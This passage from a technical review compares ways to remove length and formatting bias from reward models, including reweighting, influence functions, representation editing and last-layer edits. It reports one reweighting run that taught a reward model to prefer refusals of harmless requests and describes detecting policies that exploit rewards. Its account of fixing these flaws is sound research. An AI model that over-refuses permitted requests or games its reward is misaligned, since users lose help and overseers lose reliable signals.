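The vector dμ is the target and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues' main target is (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, which they chose after trying several targets and strengths. A second target has fifteen parts, one for each of the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in five categories: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests the model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Within each category, it raises the Easy loss, lowers the Hard loss by the same amount and leaves the Normal loss unchanged.

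Some weights are negative. In the example, doubling the target would give pair A a weight of −0.6. For such pairs, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected answers and drop the minus sign from the weight. This affects 5.3% of pairs with the three-part target and 18.1% with the fifteen-part target, so the reward model for the fifteen-part target is trained to score the originally rejected answer higher in about 13,500 pairs.

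The swap is a heuristic, and it changes the size of a pair's gradient. If the margin is 2, applying a weight of −0.6 directly would lower the margin with a gradient of size 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07. After the swap, the size is 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.53. Swapped pairs therefore have the most effect where the model was most confident in the original label.

The theory also covers only small changes, and the changes here are large. Taken literally, the three-part target at the chosen strength requires the Hard loss to fall by about 2, but even random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory gives a direction for the weights and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

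### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs with different random seeds. The gentler target is (4, −1, −2) at less than half the strength.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three-part target, gentler | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
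| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The main three-part target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Normal accuracy, where style cancels out, fell slightly, so the reward model seems to have lost much of its style bonus without getting better at judging content. This helps only if the bonus was undeserved. For comparison, SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with a different model.

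The fifteen-part target raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points, lowered Easy accuracy by only 5.6 and improved the overall score by 1.7. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell by 4.3 points. The gentler target looks like the safest of the three, since it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and barely lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2.

The gains varied by subject. With the main target, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat and from 21.4% to 35.2% on mathematics, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on code. The fifteen-part target emphasized code the most, yet accuracy on code rose only 2.1 points, which is within the noise. DynaCF's edit-based weights also helped least on code, so code may be hard for reweighting methods in general.

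### What the weights respond to

Each pair has its own weight, so a developer can see which pairs gained weight and which lost it. With the main target, pairs whose chosen answer was much longer tended to lose weight, as expected. But the correlation is only −0.23, so length differences account for about 5% of the variation in the weights. That may be why weighting by length alone did so badly, although Wang and colleagues did not tune that comparison, and a milder version might have done better.

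The weights seem to correct for formatting mostly through its link with length, even though RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown. Pairs with more bullet points, headers or numbered lists in the chosen answer also tended to lose weight, but this tendency almost disappeared among pairs whose answers differed by fewer than 30 words.

Among the Skywork collection's component datasets, OffsetBias, whose pairs were written to counter stylistic and other biases, gained weight under the fifteen-part target. Magpie Ultra lost weight, although its pairs look useful. An instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers, and a cruder base model wrote the rejected ones. These pairs generally lower the benchmark losses, but more on Easy than on Hard, so a target defined by the difference between the two splits penalizes them. This could be one reason for the drop on RewardBench 2, though Wang and colleagues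 did not test that.

### A side effect traced to 2,112 pairs

The main target greatly reduced accuracy in one category, harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these requests is to answer rather than refuse. On the Easy split of this category, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that training pairs of the same kind, in which a full answer is preferred to a short refusal, had received low or negative weights. They searched for typical refusal phrases and found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights, so retraining taught the reward model to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

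Length explained only part of the weight the refusals lost, because other pairs with an equally lopsided difference in length had a higher average weight, 0.56. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset.

To test this explanation, the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained. The drop in Easy accuracy for this category shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. Under 3% of the training data had therefore caused about two thirds of the drop. With the fifteen-part target, the drop was only 1.7 points without a manual reset.

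This is an advantage over methods that change a reward model without recording which examples mattered. But the diagnosis depended on having a benchmark category that exposed the failure. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by only 1.4 points in the same runs, so a developer who relied on that score would probably have missed the failure.

### Using the weights to train other models

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and every new target requires another training run. The method would be more practical if developers could compute the weights once and reuse them. Wang and colleagues tested this by training three other reward models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows each change in percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same model.

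| Model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three-part | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen-part | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three-part | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen-part | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-part | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen-part | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

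The main target worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the original. On Llama it had little effect, and the gain of 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, could be mostly chance. The fifteen-part weights lowered RewardBench 2 scores as much on Llama as on Gemma, but brought little of the benefit.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) also found that weights transfer across model sizes. They fitted weights with a reward model of half a billion parameters, and the same weights improved models of up to 7 billion. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, so this doesn't show that weights transfer between families either.

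Patterning gives a weight to each pair in one dataset but none to pairs collected later, which also limits its reuse. To address this, Driss and colleagues fitted a rule that calculates a weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and the two answers. A rule learned on a sample of 45,000 human preference pairs also improved training on the full set of about 155,000.

### When the target is also the test

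Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure success. They computed the susceptibilities on the same prompts they used for the headline accuracies, and they chose among targets partly by those accuracies. The 14.2-point gain on Hard might therefore overstate how much less the model relies on style outside the benchmark.

The weights probably did not memorise the benchmark. The reward model never trains on RM-Bench answers, and the three-part weights are a mixture of three lists of susceptibilities, one per split, which leaves little room to fit individual questions. Driss and colleagues adjusted every weight separately over repeated rounds of training, which leaves much more room to fit the target data, and their method sometimes overfit. When they targeted expert-level prompts with 3,000 target pairs, the first few updates improved the loss on separate test pairs,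 but later ones improved only the loss on the target pairs.

Their other results suggest that fitting weights to a small set can help on new questions of the same kind. They used half of a set of science, mathematics and coding pairs as the target and tested on the other half, where the loss fell from 0.66 to 0.56. In a related experiment with a fixed number of these pairs, using 250 as the target and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them.

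Wang and colleagues could have divided RM-Bench in the same way. Even that would not have been conclusive, because GPT-4o wrote the restyled answers throughout the benchmark, and the weights could be correcting for the way GPT-4o lengthens answers. A different benchmark in which style and correctness also conflict would be a better check.

Wang and colleagues' main independent evidence is RewardBench 2, whose prompts and answers come from neither the training data nor RM-Bench. But they consulted it when choosing the targets and strengths, so they call it a validation benchmark, not a held-out test. Choosing settings this way tends to inflate the score, so debiasing may do somewhat more harm on new data than they report. Because RewardBench 2 measures general accuracy, it can reveal damage but can't confirm that the style bias is gone.

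In all four models, the fifteen-part target lowered RewardBench 2 scores more than the main three-part one did. This fits a warning in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) that badly calibrated weights can overemphasise narrow signals and weaken broader generalisation. However, the extra detail in the target may not be the cause, because the fifteen-part weights also varied more and swapped over three times as many labels.

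### Why the choice of target matters

Optimising weights against a small dataset doesn't remove a shortcut unless that dataset penalises it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, designed a weighting method to cope with noisy labels and data of uneven quality. Its first stage sets a starting weight of

$$w^{0} = \exp(u - \gamma q)$$

where u is how much the reward model's predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off, q is how far the average prediction is from the label, and γ balances the two. A second stage alternates between training the reward model on the weighted data and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on a validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

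The method worked well for general accuracy. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 examples scored 90.5% on RewardBench, about the same as models trained on more than ten times as much data. In a comparison that used a smaller validation set, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the starting weights alone 86.4%, optimised weights alone 89.1% and the full method 90.2%.

For debiasing, though, the starting weights could be low for pairs that should get high weights. Zhang and colleagues give a low weight when the model confidently disagrees with the label, which they take as a sign of a labelling error. But a length-biased model also confidently disagrees with the labels of many counterexample pairs, the same pairs that a shortcut-reliant model would be used to find and upweight. The validation stage may not correct this, because the validation examples come from the same five datasets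 as the training data. If longer answers tend to win in both, a length bonus lowers the validation loss too.

Consistent with this, DORM cut the weight of OffsetBias from 0.16 to 0.06, whereas patterning increased the weight of the same kind of data. DORM also sets one weight per dataset, so it can't weight counterexample pairs differently from the other pairs in the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues were not trying to remove style bias and did not test for it on RM-Bench.

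### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older way to estimate how a training example affects a test loss, and *Selective Tie Learning* used them to choose ties. They use the gradients and curvature at a single trained model, while the susceptibility uses the variation among many models near it. Researchers have mostly used influence functions to find or remove individual examples, whereas patterning solves for all the data weights at once to meet several targets.

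In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find length-biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.6% of the labels so that the longer answer won. Their validation set contained only pairs in which the chosen answer was both helpful and short. The influence score ranked a random flipped pair as more harmful than a random unflipped pair about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other statistical detectors.

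As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The figure dropped to 62% when the validation set came from another dataset, HelpSteer2. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs it flagged as most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Another 38 of the flagged pairs were labelled correctly, so flipping or deleting every flagged pair would lose many correct labels.

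Keeping only the most helpful pairs can create the opposite length bias, toward short answers. Driss and colleagues scored their human preference data against the science, mathematics and coding target and kept the top 10%. The chosen answer was the shorter one in 40% of the full dataset, but in 57% of the pairs selected by influence functions and 81% of those selected by TracIn, a related method based on gradients. The reward models trained on these selections had test losses above 1.7, far worse than guessing. Driss and colleagues suggest that the models learned to reward short answers, but did not test this directly. When they kept 90% of the pairs, the chosen answer was shorter in about 41% of them, and the losses fell to around 0.63.

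## Can the shortcut be removed inside the reward model instead of in the data?

Reweighting acts on a reward model's training data. Other methods leave the preference pairs alone and act on the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes from a prompt and an answer. The model's last layer turns these numbers into a reward. If some of them encoded only length and formatting, a developer could delete those and keep the rest, but it is hard to find out which ones they are.

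### Using what all annotators share

Ng and colleagues prove their positive result in two versions. In the version without shortcut labels, each text has n hidden variables, Z, and each annotator's reward depends on a subset of them:

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here A_k is the subset that matters to annotator k, W^(k) holds that annotator's weights, and ε_k is noise. The theorem assumes that the rewards are linear in the hidden variables, that the noise has a well-behaved distribution, and that both the texts and the weights vary enough to span all n dimensions. Under these conditions, a model of this process can recover the variables that all the annotators share, possibly mixed with one another but with nothing else.

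The shared variables are the right ones to keep only under two more assumptions. Every annotator must respond to every non-spurious variable, and no spurious variable may influence every annotator. Suppose one annotator responds to accuracy, completeness and length, and another to accuracy, completeness and flattery. The method keeps accuracy and completeness. If length also sways the second annotator, the method keeps length too. If the second annotator doesn't respond to completeness, the method removes it along with length and flattery.

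The assumption that no spurious variable influences every annotator takes the place of shortcut labels. Ng and colleagues say it is necessary because a spurious factor that sways everyone looks the same as a real one. For length, one annotator who ignores it is enough to satisfy the assumption. Adding annotators makes it more likely that one of them ignores length, but also that one ignores something important, so making one of the two assumptions more likely to hold makes the other less likely to hold. The theorem also concerns numerical rewards, whereas a preference pair records only which answer won.

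Ng and colleagues' practical method, CARD, follows the other version of the theorem, which requires a surrogate S, a measurement of the shortcut such as an answer's length. S must take at least two values, and changing it must shift the distribution of the spurious variables. CARD trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a text into hidden variables and rebuild the text from them. Its loss is

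$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T \mid \hat Z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S)$$

The first term rewards reconstructing the text T accurately. The second keeps the hidden variables close to a distribution in which only the spurious group may change with S. The third penalises any statistical dependence between S and the remaining group, Ẑ_C. A small reward network then trains on Ẑ_C alone with the Bradley-Terry loss. If S is length, this would also discard information about completeness wherever longer answers tend to be more complete.

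On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones well, with an average R² of 0.83. The two tests on text involved neither length nor formatting. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually marked the better answer during training but less reliably at test time. CARD's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In the other, positive product reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. CARD's worst accuracy there was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model.

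Most of that second gain may not come from removing the shortcut, because a reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, already reached 55%. Dropping the spurious variables did cut a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The models were small, built on BERT and GPT-2, and nobody seems to have tested the label-free version on preference data.

### Compression without a named target

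*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a method that needs neither a surrogate nor several annotators. It applies the information bottleneck, an older technique for learning compact representations, to reward models. The network turns its input x into a representation h that minimises

$$I(x; h) - \lambda\, I(h; y)$$

where y is the preference label and I is mutual information. The first term charges for everything h retains about the input, and the second gives credit for whatever helps predict the preference. In principle, features that don't help predict it disappear without anyone naming them.

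Unfortunately, a shortcut helps predict the preference. In the 100 pairs where the longer answer won 80 times, recording which answer is longer takes one bit and provides 0.28 bits of information about the label, so length is worth keeping when λ is above 3.6. If recording correctness took four bits and provided 0.5 bits about the label, it would be worth keeping only when λ is above 8. With λ at 5, the bottleneck would keep length and discard correctness.

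Li and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that compression can't guarantee that a bias goes away because nothing in the objective constrains the biased attribute. Their method, DIR, adds that constraint but requires someone to name the attribute.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on detection in the journal version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward lay far from ordinary answers in the compressed representation. They penalise this distance during reinforcement learning and use the share of outliers as a warning sign. With GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM did better than a standard reward model, and the penalty improved the results further. However, a policy whose answers grow somewhat longer but stay within the normal range might not trigger the warning.

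### PRISM and its list of features

Ye and colleagues start from edits that should leave an answer's reward unchanged, such as lengthening it or altering its tone. Their method, PRISM, treats these edits as a mathematical group G. A kernel κ measures how similar two answers are, and averaging it over all edits of both answers gives a group-invariant kernel:

$$\mathcal{K}(y^{+}, y^{-}) = \int_G \int_G \kappa(g y^{+}, g' y^{-})\, d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g')$$

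This has the same value whichever versions of the two answers go in. Ye and colleagues prove that random features can approximate it, but nobody can apply every possible edit to a text. In practice, PRISM measures a list of features for each answer. Code computes length and lexical diversity, and GPT-4o scores sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The practical kernel K is 1 when two answers match on every feature and approaches 0 as they differ, so it responds to the very features that the theoretical kernel ignores. The loss is

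$$-\log \sigma(m - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

where m is the margin and ρ(r, Φ_j) is the correlation between the reward and feature j over a training batch.

Subtracting λ₁K makes pairs with similar features count only slightly more, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 and the slope of a pair's loss therefore rises by at most 11%. The subtraction also can't single out counterexample pairs, because K doesn't depend on which answer has more of a feature. Most of the debiasing probably comes from the second term, a regulariser that extends ODIN's correlation penalty to several features.

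PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model trained on data from the same collection. On RM-Bench, PRISM was compared with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on different data. PRISM's overall score was slightly higher (71.0 against 70.1), but its lead was larger on Easy (90.6 against 89.0) than on Hard (46.9 against 46.6), so these results give little sign that it relies less on style.

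Yet Ye and colleagues report almost no correlation between PRISM's rewards and answer length on the same benchmark. As with ODIN's quality head, both results can be true if they calculated the correlation over pooled answers to many different prompts.

PRISM needs no annotator to label the pairs, but it depends entirely on its list, which is questionable because it includes GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness. A reward model is largely meant to reward helpfulness, so penalising the correlation between the reward and helpfulness works against that purpose.

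### Switching off formatting features

The remaining methods edit reward models after training. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden representation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text. Public sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer already exist for Llama 3.1 8B, the base of many open reward models.

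SteerRM uses 500 contrast pairs. For each pair, GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer in Markdown, then removed the markup without changing the words. Sun and colleagues computed how much more active each feature was in the Markdown version, and ranked features by the average difference divided by its variance. The top ten respond strongly and consistently to formatting. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these ten to zero and rebuilds the hidden representation from the rest.

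| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from base Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from Llama Instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

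On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. This is roughly what would happen if the style bonus shrank and the judgement of content changed little. SteerRM cannot directly correct for length, because the two versions in each contrast pair have the same words. In one of the three pairings in the Hard split, neither answer has Markdown and the only difference in style is the level of detail.

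The gains depend on the number and source of the contrast pairs. For the Skywork model, features found with 100 pairs raised Hard accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 for 500 pairs. The largest gain, 13.2 points, came from using 500 Markdown and plain-text pairs from RM-Bench, but RM-Bench was also used to measure the improvement.

Reusing features across models is risky. Editing Tulu 3 with the features found in the Skywork model raised its Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The drop on Normal pairs, where the styles match, suggests that the edit also removed information Tulu 3 used to judge content.

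Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary. As an alternative, they subtracted the average difference between the Markdown and plain representations from every hidden state, and overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% on the six models. This comparison is harsh, though, because it subtracts the same amount from a plain answer as from a heavily formatted one. Removing only as much of that direction as each answer contains would be a fairer test.

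### Resetting neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons and needs no contrast pairs. Its method, CIRM, starts with five features that code can count: length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the count, positively or negatively. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, so they no longer respond to differences between answers.

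CIRM also uses 500 labelled pairs from RewardBench to find the neurons and choose how many to reset. It reset 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% in FsfairX. Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. The edits may have done so little because the number of neurons was chosen to give high accuracy on ordinary test pairs. In such pairs, the better response often has the favoured style too, so removing a style bonus does little to raise accuracy.

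Llama 3 8B was then trained with DPO on answers ranked by each reward model. With GRM's rankings, CIRM raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, but average answer length hardly changed, going from 2,193 to 2,201 characters. A simple length penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate to 44.5%, with answers averaging 1,571 characters, but the unadjusted win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. CIRM therefore seems to have improved the rankings without much effect on answer length.

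### Editing the last layer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the last layer. In most reward models, this layer multiplies the hidden representation h by a list of weights w and adds a constant. BiasReducer estimates a direction C in the representation that varies with an attribute such as length, then reduces the part of w that lies along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top} C}{C^{\top} C}\, C$$

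With λ = 1, the new weights ignore C completely. To find the directions, Liu and colleagues use a list of seven attributes, text measurements for each, rewrites that increase or decrease most of the attributes, and about 67,000 labelled preference pairs. For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, BiasReducer uses the answers and their scores, but no preference labels, to choose which edits to apply.

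A simplified example shows how such an edit can reduce the reward for quality. Suppose h has one coordinate for quality and one for length, and the weights are (1, 0.5). If length varied independently of quality, C would be (0, 1) and the edit would give (1, 0), as intended. But if longer answers also tend to be better, C might be (0.6, 0.8). The edit then gives (0.4, −0.3), which cuts the weight on quality by more than half and penalises length. The limit on lost accuracy should rule out the worst of these edits, but only if they lower accuracy on the held-out pairs.

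The version that combines several edits raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%, averaged over five reward models. Training the models further with an adapted form of RRM's borrowed answers instead raised it to 56.8%. On code, where reweighting had helped least, BiasReducer raised Hard accuracy from 32.4% to 43.7%. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much Markdown.

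A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get all 1,000 of those comparisons right, so this test, like the Hard split, can't show whether the edit went too far. The policy results are more reassuring. Reinforcement learning with the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model lengthened Qwen3-4B's average answer from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward, the average rose only to 285 words, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). A Llama policy also gave shorter answers with the edited reward, at about the same quality.

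### Compared with reweighting

Editing the reward model takes much less computation than Patterning, which needs heavy computation to find its weights and a new training run for every target. SteerRM needs only 500 synthetic pairs and an existing autoencoder, but the autoencoder has to run every time the model scores an answer. BiasReducer trains its own small encoder and uses far more data, but the finished edit adds no computation to scoring.

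An edit is also easier to undo or adjust. A developer can restore the old weights, weaken the edit or apply it only to some prompts, whereas changing the strength of a reweighting method means training again. But an edit doesn't give the developer a record of which pairs gained or lost influence, as reweighting does. That record helped Wang and colleagues trace a side effect of reweighting and repair most of it.

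The table compares the changes on RM-Bench, in percentage points. The reward models differ, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| Patterning, three-part target | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, fifteen-part target | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
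| SteerRM | Average of six Llama models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| CIRM | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Both approaches can remove useful content, but a network that is still training can compensate. When reweighting the training data makes length less useful for predicting the label, the network can learn to rely more on correctness, which may be why DynaCF raised Normal accuracy by 3.8 points. A finished model isn't trained further after a feature is suppressed. If that feature also helped it recognise a well-organised answer, as some formatting features may have done in Tulu 3, the model cannot learn another way to recognise one.

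## What happens when longer or better formatted answers really are better?

Reweighting the data and editing the trained model both weaken the link between style and the preferred answer. This helps only if the link doesn't reflect a real difference in quality, and longer answers can be preferred for at least three reasons.

One reason longer answers can be better is that they include more useful detail. If someone asks how to descale a kettle, one answer might be to use vinegar, while another might add how much to use, how long to wait and how often to rinse. Those details make the answer longer, and numbered steps help the reader keep their place.

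Longer answers may also be more accurate because writers who check their facts tend to write more, but asking a careless writer for 200 extra words won't make them check anything. Similarly, answers with more headings may be more accurate if a stronger language model makes fewer errors and also uses more headings.

The last is that length sways annotators. They take a long or neatly laid-out answer as a sign of effort, although it is no better than the short one.

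These causes probably coexist in most datasets, and some link length to worse answers. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research showing that language models hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure. It also analyses 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not. Penalising length there would tend to favour the sycophantic answer, even though length isn't what makes the other answers honest.

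### What reweighting can tell apart

Reweighting can't distinguish between these causes. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time, the ideal weights are 1.43 for the pairs it wins and 3.33 for the pairs it loses, whether it wins because it is more complete, because careful people wrote it, or because annotators skimmed. A reward model that measured quality perfectly could reveal when length had swayed annotators, but in real reward models length is also a proxy for aspects of quality that the models fail to measure, as in the analysis by Moya and colleagues.

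Two experiments with careful readers could separate the causes:

| Test | Fuller answers | Careful writers | Swayed annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the original pairs | Longer answer still tends to win | Longer answer still tends to win | Advantage disappears |
| Have the same writer produce a longer version | Longer version tends to win | No advantage | No advantage |

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the rewriting test with practising lawyers. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and the better answers were nearly always longer. In 300 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the top-level answer 70.3% of the time. The team then regenerated the weaker answer in each pair, aiming to make it longer than the better one by as much as it had been shorter. Preference for the top-level answer fell to 43.7%.

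Suppose that being longer adds L points to an answer's win rate, being shorter subtracts L, and everything else about the better answer adds Q:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so the better answer would win 57% of the time at equal length. The estimates are rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

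Making the same model write more changed the verdicts, so careful writing alone can't explain the lawyers' preference. Yang and colleagues stress that this result doesn't separate length bias from substance, because the regenerated answers may contain more useful analysis. The original comparisons provide weak evidence that length itself swayed the lawyers, since the size of the length gap had no clear effect. The better answer won 64.0% of the time when it was at most 337 words longer and 65.7% when it was at least 962 words longer. If most of the extra words had been useful, the larger gap would probably have mattered more.

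*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) varied what the extra words contained, with GPT-4 as both the main writer and the judge. Answers that repeated the original text three times lost to the original more often than they won. Answers GPT-4 wrote when asked for detail beat its ordinary answers, which beat its concise ones. So this judge did not reward length for its own sake, at least when the padding was as obvious as a repeated answer. Subtler padding is harder to spot, and the experiment doesn't show whether readers needed the extra detail.

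### The price of ignoring a useful signal

Debiasing makes a reward model less accurate whenever length carries information that the model can't get elsewhere. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 70 of 100 pairs. The model's only other cue to quality points to the better answer 65% of the time, whether or not that answer is longer.

The cue favours the shorter answer in 44 pairs. On average, the longer answer is better in 24.5 of them and the shorter answer in 19.5, so picking the longer answer is still right more often. Length contributes log(70/30), or 0.85, to the margin, while the cue contributes log(65/35), or 0.62, so a model trained the ordinary way always picks the longer answer, even when the cue favours the shorter one. Balanced weights cancel the contribution of length and leave only that of the cue.

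| Training | Longer answer better (70 pairs) | Shorter answer better (30 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Balanced weights | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Balancing lowers overall accuracy by five points, but the balanced model gets some of the 30 pairs right that the ordinary model always gets wrong. Which model is more accurate in use depends on t, the share of pairs there in which the longer answer is better. The ordinary model scores t and the balanced model scores 65%, so balancing improves accuracy when t is below 65%.

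Training a policy can lower t. If annotators prefer the longer answer 70% of the time because careful writing tends to be longer, a policy can learn to write more without becoming more careful, and length then stops predicting quality. If they prefer it because longer answers are more complete, length keeps predicting quality as long as the policy adds real content. If they prefer it because length itself sways them, the 70% doesn't measure quality, and always picking the longer answer matches their choices 70% of the time but finds the better answer only about half the time.

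How much balancing hurts accuracy also depends on how well the reward model judges content. If the content cue were right 75% of the time, it would outweigh length, and the ordinary model would follow it in every pair. The ordinary and balanced models would then both score 75% in both groups. Balancing would still change the size of the margins, which matters for training a policy, but not which answer wins.

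There is a cost in data too. When a share p of the pairs favours the longer answer, the ideal weights are 1/p and 1/(1 − p). Over n pairs, the weights add up to 2n and their squares add up to n/(p(1 − p)), so the effective sample size is

$$\frac{(2n)^2}{n/(p(1-p))} = 4p(1-p)\,n$$

The effective sample is 84% of the original at p = 0.7 and 36% at p = 0.9. Discarding pairs to balance the data would keep only 60% and 20%. A few lopsided groups can greatly reduce the effective sample. If p is 0.55 in half the data and 0.9 in the other half, it is 53% of the original.

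The loss in effective sample size is small at the imbalances seen in many preference datasets. In WebGPT, the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, so the effective sample is about 99% of the original. Accuracy dropped when Singhal and colleagues balanced that dataset, but lost data probably explains little of the drop, since overall balance required discarding only about 11% of the pairs. Most of it more likely came from removing a signal the model had depended on.

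### One correction for every prompt

A single figure such as 70% can be an average over very different kinds of prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for explanations, where the longer answer wins 90% of the time, and half ask for simple facts, where length makes no difference and the longer answer wins 50% of the time. The longer answer then wins 70% of the time overall.

An auxiliary model that sees only length learns how often longer answers are preferred overall, so the weights subtract 0.85 from the longer answer's margin in every comparison. Without the weights, a reward model that can read the prompt would learn a length bonus of 2.20 for explanations and zero for factual answers. With them, it learns 1.35 and −0.85, so it keeps most of the bonus for long explanations but now penalises long factual answers. Separate weights for each kind of prompt would avoid this penalty, but they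 would also remove the whole bonus for long explanations, whether or not those explanations really are better.

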